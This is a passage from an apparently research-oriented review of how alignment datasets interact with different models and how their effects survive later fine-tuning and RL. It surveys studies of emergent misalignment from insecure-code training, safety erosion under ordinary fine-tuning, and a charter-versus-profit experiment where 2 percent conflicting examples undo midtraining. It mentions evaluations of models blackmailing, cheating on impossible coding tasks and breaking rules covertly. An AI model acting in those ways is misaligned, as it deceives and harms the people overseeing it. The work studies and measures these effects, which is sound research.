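The rise on the Qwen models is probably real, though chance could explain it on either model alone if each rate came from 400 answers. But both models also got worse between 500 and 2,500 examples on a second set of harmful requests, from 3.3 to 6.9 percent and from 3.0 to 5.4 percent. On that test, 500 and 1,000 examples were about equally good for Qwen, so the exact best dose is uncertain.

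The number of examples may not have caused the rise. Every model trained for ten epochs at every dose, in batches of 32, so the smallest dose took about 31 gradient steps and the largest about 780. The Qwen models may have trained too long on a narrow kind of data. If so, 2,500 examples could have been the best dose with fewer epochs.

Another experiment in the same paper supports this explanation. The researchers mixed the same numbers of safety examples into training on math problems (six epochs) or medical questions (two epochs). On all four models and both tasks, the unsafe rate on DirectHarm fell with each increase in safety examples, up to 2,500. On Qwen-2 with math problems, for example, it fell from 19.5 to 13.7 percent. The difference between the families therefore depends on the training recipe, and 500 examples isn't a general limit for Qwen.

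All four models had also received safety training before the experiment, to different degrees. At the start, Llama-2 gave unsafe answers 5 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for Qwen-2. The table shows the effect of adding more safety data to finished chat models, which could be quite different from the effect on base models that have never learned to refuse.

*Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) reports a larger difference between two reasoning models fine-tuned on STAR-1, a safety dataset written with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. On a safety test scored from 0 to 1, the dataset raised scores by 0.39 for a Qwen model that had already learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1, but by only 0.02 for IBM's Granite 4.0. Granite started with the higher score but still had room to improve, since the Qwen model overtook it.

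This comparison doesn't show that another dataset would be better for Granite, since Granite might respond weakly to any safety data. On the Qwen model, Jia and colleagues also tried two other safety datasets, which had little effect or made some scores worse. Testing every dataset on every model would show whether the three datasets rank differently on Granite.

### Emergent misalignment in twelve models

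In the widest comparison across models that uses bad data, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) fine-tuned two versions of 12 open models, one on insecure code and one on secure code. The models had 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. Each version completed 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about what it would do after a betrayal, and a judge scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. The difference in score between a model's two versions measures the effect of the insecure code, separate from the effect of fine-tuning on code in general. The interaction between dataset and model is the variation in this difference across models.

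The results varied widely. Insecure code made only two models significantly more misaligned with both seeds. DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest, scored 3.1 and 4.4 points lower than its secure version, and Qwen3-235B scored 1.0 and 1.2 points lower. The effect was significant in three others with only one seed. An experiment on a single small model could easily have led to the conclusion that insecure code is harmless outside of coding.

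Some of the models without a significant effect may still have been misaligned. Dubiński and colleagues found that questions resembling the training data can bring out misbehavior that ordinary questions miss, and most of these 240 sentences have nothing to do with code. The cut-off for significance also makes similar models look different. With one seed, Llama-3.1-70B had a difference of 0.99 points and missed the cut-off, while a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model passed it with 1.00.

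The kind of bad data matters too. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all of them became significantly misaligned on the same test. This is partly because the test includes questions about safety and harm, which are close to the subject of the training data. Even so, a model that is little affected by training on insecure code may still become misaligned when trained on other bad data.

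Schreiber and Goldstein also tested the models at several points during training. They looked for the last point at which the insecure version wasn't significantly worse than the secure one, and measured how much of the coding task the model had learned by then. In five of the seven combinations of model and seed that had shown misalignment, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90 percent of the task progress. With one seed, for example, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93 percent of the task after 8 of 40 steps, before the misalignment appeared.

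So models can differ at the end of training partly because some reach the harmful stage sooner. If every model in the grid is trained for the same number of steps, they are compared at different stages of learning. Testing each model at several points during training would show whether a resistant model is merely slow.

The results on early stopping are promising, but "not significantly worse" is a lenient standard for safety, because noisy data can hide a real difference. On prompts designed to provoke bad behavior, the early-stopped version of Qwen3-235B did about as badly as the fully trained one. Early stopping worked better on DeepSeek-V3.1. For models trained on medical advice, early stopping never avoided the misalignment while keeping 90 percent of what the model had learned.

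### Why models respond differently

Earlier safety training may affect how much a model changes. If a model already refuses most harmful requests, safety data can improve it less, and bad data may harm it more. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models with better initial alignment got worse by more when trained on insecure code (a correlation of −0.60 between initial alignment and the change). But initial alignment didn't predict the difference between the insecure and secure versions, so well-aligned models may be more sensitive to fine-tuning of any kind.

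Model size may also matter. In the same study, insecure code tended to have a larger effect on larger models, with a correlation of 0.67 across 13 models, including GPT-4o, whose size is estimated. The correlation depends on the models above 200 billion parameters, and Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that one or two large models, or differences between model families, could explain it. With medical advice, the correlation was 0.90. If size matters this much, the models of 7 or 8 billion parameters used in most safety experiments are a poor guide to the largest models.

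Pretraining affects how familiar a dataset is to a model. Harada and colleagues found that training on text the base model could already predict well usually led to larger gains. Predictability was a better indicator of success than whether the training data and the benchmark covered similar subjects. Jia and colleagues found that STAR-1 was easier to predict for the model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1 than for Granite. Familiarity could explain why models often do well when trained on data generated by themselves or related models.

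Predictability may not be the cause, however, because a dataset that is easy to predict could also be cleaner or better written. A stronger test would be to rewrite the same lessons in each model's own style and check whether the ranking of models changes with the style.

The chat format can have a similar effect. Fine-tuning examples need markers that separate the user's words from the assistant's, and a model may already have been trained with a particular set. Harada and colleagues used one simple question-and-answer format for all their models, which makes the comparison uniform but could still suit some models better than others. Training each model in two formats would show how much of the interaction comes from the format.

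The learning rate is easier to change, and it can have a large effect. Schreiber and Goldstein retrained GPT-4o on insecure code at 3 percent of the default learning rate, which removed about three-quarters of the misalignment while keeping 98 percent of the performance on the coding task. So a grid that uses the same learning rate for every model may be measuring which models that rate suits. Tuning the rate separately for each model would remove this problem but require more runs.

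### Choosing data with one model for another

Developers often use a model to pick the best examples from a large dataset. Doing this with a small or older model is cheaper, but it only works if the chosen examples also suit the model they want to train. Most tests of this have measured capabilities, with mixed results.

Data selection seems to carry over fairly well between models in the same family. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) selected several subsets of a dataset using a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, then trained the 7-billion-parameter version on them. The subsets' rankings on the two models had a correlation of 0.82. The small model was useful for ruling out bad subsets, but less reliable for choosing between good ones.

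Some methods avoid the question by scoring the data with the same model they will train. *InstructDiff* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes a model on a small random sample, scores each example by how the fine-tuning changes the model's uncertainty about it, and typically keeps a tenth of the data. A Qwen model trained on the selected tenth of a set of math problems averaged 31.6 on five tests, compared with 27.1 after training on the whole set. Scoring with another model might select different examples, but this result doesn't show how much worse the Qwen model would do if trained on those.

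For safety data, *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that 700 selected examples worked about as well as all 40,000 in a set of jailbreak data. Training on the full set cut the success rate of attacks from 19–38 percent to 1–2.5 percent. The selection method worked on several kinds of models, but that doesn't show that the same 700 examples would suit all of them. Attack success rates after training were also so low that it is hard to tell whether the full set worked better.

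*Pick the Mixture, Not the Samples* (2026) treats how much data to take from each category and which examples to take within it as separate choices. Its researchers made both choices with a Qwen model and trained a small Llama model on the result. Over five runs, this did no better than a baseline that sampled from each category without the new method (a difference of −0.03, well within chance). When they kept Qwen's proportions but rescored the examples with Llama, the selection beat the baseline by 0.09, a significant difference.

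If this also holds for alignment data, a developer could reuse another team's balance of, for example, refusals, harmless requests and ethical advice, and only score the examples again. That would be much less work than repeating the search for a good mixture. Nobody seems to have tested this on safety behavior, where even the right balance might depend on how much the model already refuses.

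## Experiments that continue training on other tasks

Developers often train a model on mathematics, code and tool use after the alignment data, and a company that licenses the model may fine-tune it again for its own purposes. A dataset that looks excellent right after alignment training may therefore lose most of its effect before anyone uses the model.

### The persistence curve

A persistence curve plots the response against the amount of later training on tasks unrelated to alignment, measured in examples, tokens or steps. The dose of alignment data stays fixed. Two alignment datasets that produce equal responses before the later training can produce different responses after it.

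The measurement needs a control model that skips the alignment data but receives the same later training, because later training can change behavior by itself. In an invented example, a model misbehaves in 40 percent of test runs, and datasets A and B each lower the rate to 5 percent. After further training on code, the rate is 12 percent for the model trained on A, 30 percent for the one trained on B and 35 percent for the control. The share of the effect that remains is

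persistence = (control after − treated after) / (control before − treated before)

This gives 66 percent for A and 14 percent for B. Using the control's original 40 percent in both places would give 80 and 29 percent, because that would attribute to the alignment data a five-point drop that the code training caused.

Persistence also changes efficiency ratios. Suppose that D million tokens of dataset A lower a misalignment rate of 40 percent by 40 · D/(D + 2) percentage points, and the same amount of dataset B lowers it by 40 · D/(D + 20) points. B then needs ten times as much data as A to reach any given rate. Now suppose that later training removes half of A's effect and a tenth of B's, and leaves the control's rate at 40 percent. A final rate of 25 percent then takes 6 million tokens of A or 14.3 million of B, a ratio of 2.4. A final rate of 21 percent takes 38 million tokens of A but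 only 22.4 million of B, and no amount of A gives a final rate below 20 percent.

This calculation assumes that later training removes the same share of the effect at every dose. Some of the experiments below suggest otherwise.

### Safety lost to ordinary instructions

In an early study of finished chat models, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat for one epoch on public datasets not designed to do harm. They then gave the models 330 requests that violate OpenAI's or Meta's usage policies. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5.

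| Later training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | not tested | 0% → 18.8% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt. Some kinds of safety, including refusals to help with malware, fraud and political campaigning, were consistently easier to lose than others. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made models lose more of their safety.

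Training for more epochs didn't always raise the harmfulness rate further. Qi and colleagues suggest that an overfitted model also gets worse at answering harmful requests. A persistence curve can therefore appear to recover because the model is losing ability. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found this when they fine-tuned models on harmless tasks.

These results show that ordinary data can undo safety training, but they don't show which alignment data would have had longer-lasting effects. Both models had already been through their developers' full safety training, so the experiment couldn't separate the effects of one alignment dataset from those of another.

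### The elasticity theory

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offer a theory of why alignment is easy to undo. It starts from the fact that predicting text is equivalent to compressing it. If a model gives a passage a high probability, a suitable code can store the passage in few bits, so training a model to predict its data also trains it to compress that data.

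A model of limited size can't compress all its training data perfectly. When it learns from several datasets, it reduces the total number of bits most by fitting the largest one well. Ji and colleagues compare pretraining text to a big city and alignment data to a surrounding village, in a region that directs its resources to the city first.

They then consider what happens when a small third dataset, such as later fine-tuning data, disturbs the model. Their main theorem implies that, up to a constant factor,

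change in fit to alignment data / change in fit to pretraining data = size of pretraining data / size of alignment data

With 5 trillion tokens of pretraining text and 50 million of alignment data, the fit to the alignment data would change about 100,000 times as much as the fit to the pretraining text. The paper compares the two datasets to springs joined end to end. The smaller dataset acts as the weaker spring, which stretches further under the same force.

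The theorem compares pretraining data with alignment data inside one model, not two alignment datasets in two models. It therefore doesn't imply that a very efficient alignment dataset is fragile, or that the effect of Anthropic's 3 million tokens of advice would be much easier to undo with further training than that of its 85 million tokens of honeypot transcripts. The theorem also treats the model as if it compressed all the data together, so the order of training doesn't matter, and it describes fit to text instead of behavior.

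The experiments by Ji and colleagues also don't support a simple rule that alignment lasts longer with more data. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe examples started out safer but lost that safety faster, an effect the researchers call rebound. The idea, as *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) explains it, is that deeper alignment moves a model further from its stable pretrained state, which creates a stronger pull back. Rebound was also faster at first in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

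However, the unsafe examples directly contradict the alignment data, which is a different and probably harsher test than later training on mathematics or code.

A second experiment tested whether models resist alignment. The researchers saved copies of a model at three points during fine-tuning, then trained earlier copies on later copies' responses and later copies on earlier ones'. In all 27 comparisons, the training loss was lower when the model moved back toward an earlier state. This fits the theory but is weak evidence for it, because some of the gaps were tiny, such as 0.2320 against 0.2327, and the earlier copies' responses may simply have been easier to predict.

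### Narrow data and faster relearning

The variety of the alignment data may matter as well as its size. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derived a formula for how each step of fine-tuning changes a model's chance of giving an aligned response. The change has two parts. A driving force depends on the new training data, and a rebound force depends only on the model's current behavior. In the simplest case, the rebound force at one point in a response is

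rebound = −s · (sum of pᵢ²) + (1 − s) · (sum of qᵢ²)

Here s is the chance that the response will be aligned. The pᵢ are the probabilities of each possible next token in aligned responses, and the qᵢ are the same probabilities in misaligned ones. A negative result means a pull away from alignment.

The sums of squares measure how narrow the model's responses are. The first sum is 1 if every refusal starts with the same word, and 0.1 if refusals start with ten different words equally often. For a model that is safe 90 percent of the time and whose unsafe answers have ten equally common openings, the rebound force is −0.89 with one refusal opening and −0.08 with ten. Data unrelated to safety has only a weak driving force, so the rebound should matter most when later training uses such data.

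Huang and colleagues built four safety datasets, ranging from refusals from one fixed template to responses in many styles. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B on each, then continued training on either harmful answers or Alpaca's ordinary instructions. Starting from the same safety rate, the models trained on narrower data lost their safety faster with both kinds of further training. Each result is an average over three seeds.

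The Alpaca version is close to an ideal persistence test because it uses unrelated later data and compares models at equal starting points. Its result supports the prediction, although researchers can't measure the two forces directly in models of this size. More varied data also produced models that were safer initially, so a developer who looked only at initial safety would still have chosen the better data here. Kim and Kim's finding that a fixed opening phrase increases over-refusal gives developers another reason to vary their refusals.

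Behavior can also return to its starting level without the model losing everything it learned. Huang and colleagues trained models on safe responses for different numbers of steps and then reversed the training. They selected checkpoints that were about as unsafe as the original model and trained them on safe responses again. Models that had trained longer in the first round became safe faster in the second. The same pattern appeared when they trained models to write positive or negative film reviews.

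A persistence curve based on behavior can therefore understate how much of the training's effect remains. If a model first needed 1,000 safety examples and later needs only 100 to recover, the first 1,000 still have some value. A developer could measure this by recording the dose needed to restore the original behavior. Likewise, models that had learned broad misbehavior and then unlearned it picked it up again quickly.

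### Why the midtraining results conflict

Experiments with documents about well-behaved AI have reached different conclusions about persistence. Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a model in Anthropic's smaller Haiku class:

1. A baseline with ordinary fine-tuning, mostly on harmless tasks such as math and coding.
2. A model trained on documents about Claude's constitution, followed by the same fine-tuning.
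3. A model trained on the documents, followed by high-quality fine-tuning data about avoiding harm.
4. A model trained on the documents, followed by answers to users' questions about its values and beliefs.

They then trained all four models with RL in environments that target harmlessness, and tracked them on honeypots, questions about the constitution and a light version of the automated alignment assessment. The improvements from the documents and the better fine-tuning data lasted through RL. Alignment also continued to improve during RL, including in the baseline.

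The later training in this experiment also taught good behavior, so it isn't quite a persistence test in the sense used here. The researchers chose environments that seemed most likely to reduce misalignment. The experiment shows that the baseline didn't catch up when it received more safety training, but not how much of the documents' effect would survive a long period of RL on coding alone.

In March 2026, OpenAI ran a test closer to that. Its researchers started with a pretrained model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. They trained one version on 340 million tokens of documents by Tice and colleagues in which AI systems choose the aligned action, and another on the same amount of text about AI systems that choose the misaligned action. A third version received neither set. All three then went through fine-tuning and RL on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions,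 without any safety training.

On multiple-choice questions like those used by Tice and colleagues, the models ranked as expected, with those trained on aligned documents first, those trained on neither kind of document second, and those trained on misaligned documents last. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and even smaller on questions less closely related to the documents.

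On most of the chat tests, the model trained on aligned documents and the one trained on misaligned documents scored similarly, and both did at least as well as the model trained on neither. On a benchmark about difficult tradeoffs that affect human well-being, the model trained on misaligned documents scored better than the one trained on aligned documents. On tests with tools, which included opportunities to break rules secretly or cheat on impossible coding tasks, the three models' average scores didn't differ significantly.

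Scores on every chat test except blackmail improved during RL, whichever documents the model had read, and the models didn't return to bad behavior. The documents mattered less than the later training, and they may never have had much effect on the more distant tests. To distinguish forgetting from a failure to generalize, researchers have to show that there was an effect on the same test before the later training began.

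The table compares these two experiments with two others that used documents.

| Study | Documents | Later training | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kutasov and colleagues | Claude's constitution | Fine-tuning, then RL for harmlessness | Honeypots, questions about values, automated assessment | Improvement lasts |
| OpenAI | Fictional AI systems making choices | Reasoning training without safety data | Multiple choice, chat, tools | Clear difference only near the documents |
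| Tice and colleagues | Fictional AI systems making choices | Fine-tuning and preference tuning, some of it on safety | Multiple choice | Large benefit remains |
| Brazilek and Tidmarsh | AI and compassion for animals | Ordinary instructions | Open questions about animals | Advantage over chats disappears |

The type of document could explain some of the conflict. Anthropic's documents describe the model's own intended character, and some of the fine-tuning that follows draws on the same principles. The documents OpenAI used show many fictional AI systems in dangerous situations. A model could learn what happens in those stories without concluding that it should act like the AI systems in them.

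Differences in later training are at least as plausible an explanation. OpenAI left out safety data to isolate the effect of the documents. If the documents mainly help a model learn more from later safety training, as Anthropic's results suggest, leaving that data out would remove much of their benefit.

The companies' tests also differ, and their results seem to conflict less on the one test they both used. On OpenAI's version of the blackmail scenario, the model trained on aligned documents behaved better than the one trained on misaligned documents. Training on either kind of document also improved behavior substantially compared with training on neither. Anthropic might have seen similar results if it had run only that test.

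The experiments by Tice and colleagues and by OpenAI also suggest that training on documents about misaligned AI can be better than training on no such documents, once the model has been through post-training. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, the model trained on these documents chose misaligned actions more often than the untreated model before post-training, but less often afterward. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about alignment failures may help the model notice them, which could help it learn from RL. Anthropic's RL comparison had no model trained on unrelated or misaligned documents, so some of the improvement could have come from training on documents about AI behavior of any kind.

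The post-training used by Tice and colleagues also favored persistence by repeating multiple-choice questions from midtraining, which kept the test's format familiar. After post-training, with a system prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behavior, the model trained on aligned documents chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time. The model that had post-training but not the documents chose it 34 percent of the time.

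An experiment that applied each kind of later training to models trained on each company's documents would show which difference matters most. Testing all the models on the same honeypots before and after the later training would settle much of the disagreement.

### How the animal-welfare advantage disappeared

Brazilek and Tidmarsh measured three points on a persistence curve. They trained one animal-compassion model on documents and another on chats, then trained both further on ordinary instructions. The table shows the scores on their test of moral reasoning about animals.

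| Later training examples | Trained on documents | Trained on chats | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.8% | 40.4% | 36.4 points |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% | 6.2 points |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% | 0.5 points |

The difference shrank at first because the document model lost almost 29 points during the first 2,500 examples. It kept shrinking during the next 2,500 because the chat model improved more than the document model did. The difference alone would therefore suggest that the documents' effect was still fading, even though the document model's score was rising.

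Oddly, training on ordinary instructions made a model more compassionate toward animals. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suspect this happened because their animal chats and the later data were structured differently. Better answers in general may also score higher on the test. In another of their experiments, ordinary fine-tuning raised a base model's score from 10.2 percent to between 17 and 20 percent without any animal data. A control with no animal training would be needed at every point to tell how much of the 52 percent still comes from the documents.

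A dataset can lose its advantage over another and still have an effect. Animal documents made the model more compassionate toward people than documents about urban density did, and that difference remained significant after later instruction tuning. Developers need to know whether the advantage lasts if they are choosing between documents and chats, and whether the effect lasts if they are deciding whether to use the documents at all.

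In a related experiment, SFT on ordinary instructions greatly reduced compassion scores, but RL that rewarded generally good answers didn't. RL trains a model on its own responses, so it may be less likely to change behavior that doesn't affect the reward. Anthropic's results are consistent with this, though its RL also rewarded harmlessness.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that they saw more forgetting than Tice and colleagues did because they trained on documents after instruction tuning instead of before it. That can't be the whole explanation, because their comparison of SFT and RL started from a base model and SFT still eroded the effect. The difference in dose may also contribute, since Tice and colleagues trained on about a thousand times as many document tokens.

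### Safety training followed by helpfulness training

In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) tested how models use tools, whereas most of the results so far concern what models say. The experiment used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a second model simulates the tools. In one task, a user asks to increase a patient's dose of diabetes medicine without saying by how much. Before safety training, a Qwen model guessed a new dose and entered it in the patient's records. After safety training, it asked the user for the dose.

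Plaut preference-tuned four open models for safety and then for helpfulness. On average, 84 percent of the safety improvement remained after the helpfulness training, ranging from 64 to 105 percent across models. A figure above 100 means that safety rose slightly during helpfulness training, which could be due to chance. Each experiment used three seeds, and the results and the training data were scored by different judge models.

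The formula compares three models:

persistence = (safety then helpfulness − helpfulness only) / (safety only − helpfulness only)

All the terms in the formula are safety scores. If a model scores 2.5 after safety training alone, 1.5 after helpfulness training alone and 2.34 after safety training followed by helpfulness training, persistence is 84 percent. The control, which is trained only on helpfulness, gets the same kind of later training as the safety-trained model. However, the formula also uses this control, instead of the original model, as the baseline for the initial improvement from safety training.

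In the opposite order, with helpfulness training first, only 4 to 11 percent of the helpfulness improvement remained after safety training, so preference tuning doesn't preserve earlier training in general. Plaut suggests that a model trained for safety may already be close to a local optimum for helpfulness, which would leave later helpfulness training little to change.

The helpfulness training may also have been too weak to change much, which Plaut considers unlikely but hasn't ruled out. The experiment tests only one amount of later training, and that training uses the same tasks and tools as the safety training. Safe habits survive more easily under these conditions than they would through a month of training on code. The 84 percent result is encouraging, but it is only one point on a persistence curve that could fall steeply with more training.

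These results are compatible with those of Qi and colleagues, because refusing a harmful request and asking for missing information are different behaviors. The open models Plaut started with did badly on ToolEmu even though their developers had already given them safety training. A measurement of how well refusals persist may therefore be a poor guide to careful behavior with tools.

### Equal results with different retention

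In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether performance after one stage of training predicts what remains after the next, though not with alignment data. In their main example, they pretrained a model with 135 million parameters on web text, trained it on texts about music, and then fine-tuned it on chemistry. For some versions, they also included part of the music data in pretraining.

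The researchers continued the music training until it stopped helping, at which point all the versions predicted music texts about equally well. After the chemistry training, the versions with more music in their pretraining data had lost less of this ability. Comparing the versions only immediately after the music training would not have revealed this benefit.

Some versions had seen more music data in total, so the researchers also ran the experiment with a fixed amount. Each model saw every music text once, either during pretraining or afterward. Moving more of the texts into pretraining made results worse before the chemistry training but better after it. The best way to divide a limited dataset therefore depends on whether the developer measures performance before or after later training.

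Feng and colleagues think early exposure lets a model store a skill in more specialized features, which later training disturbs less. The benefits also appeared when instruction data replaced the music data, and in a model with 1 billion parameters. Repeating earlier data during post-training also helped, as did dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

The experiment measures how well small models predict text, and nobody has shown that honesty or acceptance of oversight follows the same pattern. But it does show that models trained on the same data can perform equally well and then differ after further training. This gives developers a reason to be careful with the finding by Tice and colleagues that documents added late in training work almost as well as those added early, since models trained in these two ways could still differ after more training.

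### The method and amount of later training

The training method can change how much safety a model loses. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) used six methods to fine-tune chat models on mathematics, engineering, law and cybersecurity. These included ordinary SFT and a method that penalizes a model for moving too far from its original predictions. Another, inoculation prompting, adds explicit requests for bad behavior to some training prompts, so that the model is less likely to behave badly without such a request.

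Jailbreak success rates were similar across methods after 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of training but differed from 200,000 tokens onward. Anyone who stopped testing persistence at 50,000 tokens would have concluded that the method hardly matters. On the mathematics task, a jailbreak prompt to play a character without rules became much more effective after ordinary SFT than after most of the alternatives.

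The ranking of the methods is less certain than this suggests. Across all five jailbreaks and all amounts of mathematics training, attacks succeeded an average of 8.5 percent of the time after ordinary SFT and 11.5 percent after the method that keeps the model close to its original predictions. The best method, ORPO, averaged 6.8 percent, but it also trained the model on pairs of safe and unsafe responses, so the later training wasn't purely on mathematics. On the other three subjects, the differences were mostly within the margin of error.

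The methods ranked differently on personality tests. After 400,000 to 800,000 tokens, ordinary SFT and inoculation prompting had both made the Llama model more likely to agree with manipulative or narcissistic statements. ORPO and the method that limits changes had almost no such effect. Inoculation prompting can therefore seem protective on jailbreak tests but ineffective on personality tests, so a single persistence curve can't fully describe how well alignment lasts.

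A method can preserve alignment partly by teaching the model less of the new task. After 800,000 tokens, jailbreaks succeeded slightly less often against the ORPO model (8.7 percent) than against the model trained with inoculation prompting (9.3 percent), but the ORPO model solved only 60.0 percent of the math problems, compared with 73.5 percent. Vennemeyer and colleagues plot safety against task performance for this reason, and researchers comparing alignment datasets should do the same.

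### What an efficiency claim should state about later training

Researchers who make an efficiency claim should report the type, amount and method of training that followed the alignment data. "The effect survives RL" could describe a short run that rewards harmless answers or a long one that rewards only working code. They should also report whether any of the later data contradicted the alignment data and whether it included safety examples, because a few of these can preserve the effects of earlier training.

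Anthropic's 28-fold ratio comes from models tested right after fine-tuning, so it is most useful to a developer who will put the advice data near the end of training. A developer who runs months of RL afterward needs the ratio at the end of that RL, which might be higher or lower. The same is true of the 10- to 60-fold savings from midtraining documents, which Li and colleagues also measured right after fine-tuning.

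Researchers can check this with fairly little compute, because one continued training run can provide a persistence curve if they save and test the model along the way. Comparing two datasets takes three such runs, one for each dataset and one for a control, plus repeats with other seeds. The models trained on the two datasets should start at the same misalignment rate, well above zero.

To calculate a new efficiency ratio, though, the researchers would have to take models trained on several doses of each dataset and train them further. For the invented datasets at the start of this section, a complete claim would be that B needs 10 times as much data as A to reach a misalignment rate of 25 percent before any further training, but only 2.4 times as much to have that rate after a stated amount of fine-tuning on code with no safety data.

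## Experiments that add a little conflicting or protective data

After alignment training, a model may train on some data that contradicts what it has learned, as when a company fine-tunes it on its best sales chats and a few of them mislead the customer. A developer can also mix in some safety examples to keep the model from losing its good behavior. Either kind of data can have an effect out of proportion to its size.

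### Charter or profit

Baines and colleagues tested how well the effects of midtraining hold up when fine-tuning data contradicts them. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign ships' crews to trading runs under a charter with seven rules. Under three of the rules, a crew qualifies only if it has enough skill, any required specialty, and fewer than three runs so far that week. The other four rank the qualifying crews, starting with the one that has had the fewest runs that year. The charter never mentions money, but a clerk could ignore the charter and maximize profit by picking the cheapest crew.

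The researchers midtrained some copies of each base model on documents about clerks who follow the charter, and others on documents about clerks who maximize profit. They midtrained control models only on ordinary text. After a short round of instruction tuning, every model trained on 8,192 sample assignments in which following the charter and maximizing profit lead to the same crew, so the examples teach the task without showing which motive is right. In the test, the two motives lead to different crews, and the charter's crew costs on average about 1.5 times as much as the cheapest.

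With 190 million tokens of midtraining, the version of GLM-4.5-Air (110 billion parameters) trained on documents about the charter chose the charter's crew 90 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for the control. The version trained on documents about profit chose the cheapest crew 92 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for the control. All three models had the same fine-tuning data, which left open how to choose a crew, so the differences came from the midtraining documents.

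The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2 percent, with assignments in which the clerk violates the charter by picking the cheapest crew. The charter model then followed the charter only 13 percent of the time. The table shows the share of test assignments that went to the charter's crew. It also includes a version with 164 examples that favor the charter instead.

| Model | Midtraining | Ambiguous examples only | 2% favor profit | 2% favor the charter |
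|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Control | 22% | 8% | 65% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Charter, 50 million tokens | 65% | 9% | 88% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Control | 43% | 10% | 85% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Charter, 190 million tokens | 75% | 5% | 91% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Control | 37% | 5% | 77% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Charter, 190 million tokens | 90% | 13% | 92% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Charter, 1 billion tokens | 89% | 17% | 94% |

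Adding the conflicting examples also lowered the control's rate, so the drop from 90 to 13 percent isn't entirely due to losing the effect of midtraining. The documents' advantage over the control shrank from 53 percentage points to 8 on GLM and disappeared on the two Gemma models.

In the reverse case, 164 examples favored the charter, and the model midtrained on profit documents went from choosing the cheapest crew 92 percent of the time to 46 percent. Baines and colleagues describe this as a reversal, but the model still chose the cheapest crew more often than the charter's crew (38 percent). The control fell by the same 46 points, from 55 to 9 percent, so the profit documents raised the rate by 37 points both before and after the conflicting examples. This was the only case with much resistance to the conflicting examples, though. On Gemma 27B, the same gap shrank from 37 points to 6.

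### Midtraining dose against fine-tuning mix

The full experiment is a grid that varies the dose of midtraining, from 1 million to 1 billion tokens, and the mix of fine-tuning examples, from ones that favor profit to ones that favor the charter. On all three models, changing the mix had a much larger effect than changing the dose.

After training on ambiguous examples, Gemma 12B chose the charter's crew 18, 39, 49 and 65 percent of the time at charter doses of 1, 5, 19 and 50 million tokens. A smaller Gemma model, with 4 billion parameters, chose it about 11 percent of the time at every dose. When 2 percent of the examples favored profit, Gemma 12B's rates at the same four doses were 7, 7, 9 and 9 percent. For GLM, increasing the dose from 190 million to 1 billion tokens raised the rate with conflicting examples from 13 to 17 percent. More documents might eventually make a model robust to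 the conflicting examples, but at this pace it would take an impractical number of them.

The control models give a rough idea of the noise. Gemma 27B's controls differed only in how much ordinary text they were trained on, yet their charter rates after ambiguous examples ranged from 26 to 43 percent with no clear trend. So a gap of 10 or 15 points between two cells of the grid could be chance, but the collapse under conflicting data is far too large to be explained that way.

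### Why the token ratio misleads

The conflicting data may amount to more than a few tens of thousands of tokens. Baines and colleagues variously give its size as 45,000, 80,000 and 180,000 tokens. Its examples are 300 to 1,200 tokens long, so 164 of them should total between 49,000 and 197,000 tokens. Depending on which of the three figures is used, the 190 million tokens of midtraining data are about 4,200, 2,400 or 1,100 times as large.

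These ratios don't measure how much evidence each side had. The training loss counted only the assistant's responses, which are a tiny part of each example. Although the 164 examples are only 2 percent of the fine-tuning set, they are its only evidence about which motive to follow, because the other 8,028 fit both motives. A model that learned to always pick the cheapest crew would have made no mistakes on the set.

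The examples also show the model doing what the test measures, while many of the documents only describe it. On Gemma 12B, 50 million tokens of charter documents raised the charter rate to 65 percent. Adding 164 charter examples to the fine-tuning data of four control models raised it to between 65 and 73 percent. On this test, 164 demonstrations were therefore at least as effective as 50 million tokens of documents, though the documents presumably taught the model more about the charter than the test measures.

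About half of the charter documents work through a specific decision, and the rest discuss the practice in general terms. When the researchers replaced the worked cases with the same number of tokens of general discussion, the 12-billion-parameter model's charter rate was 37 percent instead of 65 percent. The control's rate was 22 percent, so roughly two-thirds of the documents' effect depended on the worked cases. Even within midtraining, worked cases seem to have more effect per token than general discussion.

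### Rules that no example demonstrates

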